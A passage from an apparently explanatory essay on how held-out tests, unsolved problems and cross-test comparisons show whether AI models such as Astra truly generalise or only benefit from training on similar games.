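Keeping the test games secret ensures that the model has not practised on those particular games, but the developer may have trained it on many games of the same kind. Similarly, Garg and colleagues tested their transformer on weight vectors it had never trained on, though these came from its training distribution. An unsolved mathematical problem gives a stronger guarantee that the model has not seen the answer, but the model may still have trained on the techniques that lead to it.

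Low scores are equally ambiguous. Astra solved nearly all of the games with the adapter, so its failures in the standard harness did not show that it was unable to learn them.

Comparisons across tests are more informative when the explanations predict different results. If a model improved only because it was trained on one style of game, its advantage should shrink as the rules and format become less similar to that style. Witness is an early test of this kind, but it has too few published details to measure how quickly the advantage shrinks. A developer could run a much better experiment by training a second model without a whole category of games and comparing the two. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model because they can't inspect its training data or afford to retrain it.
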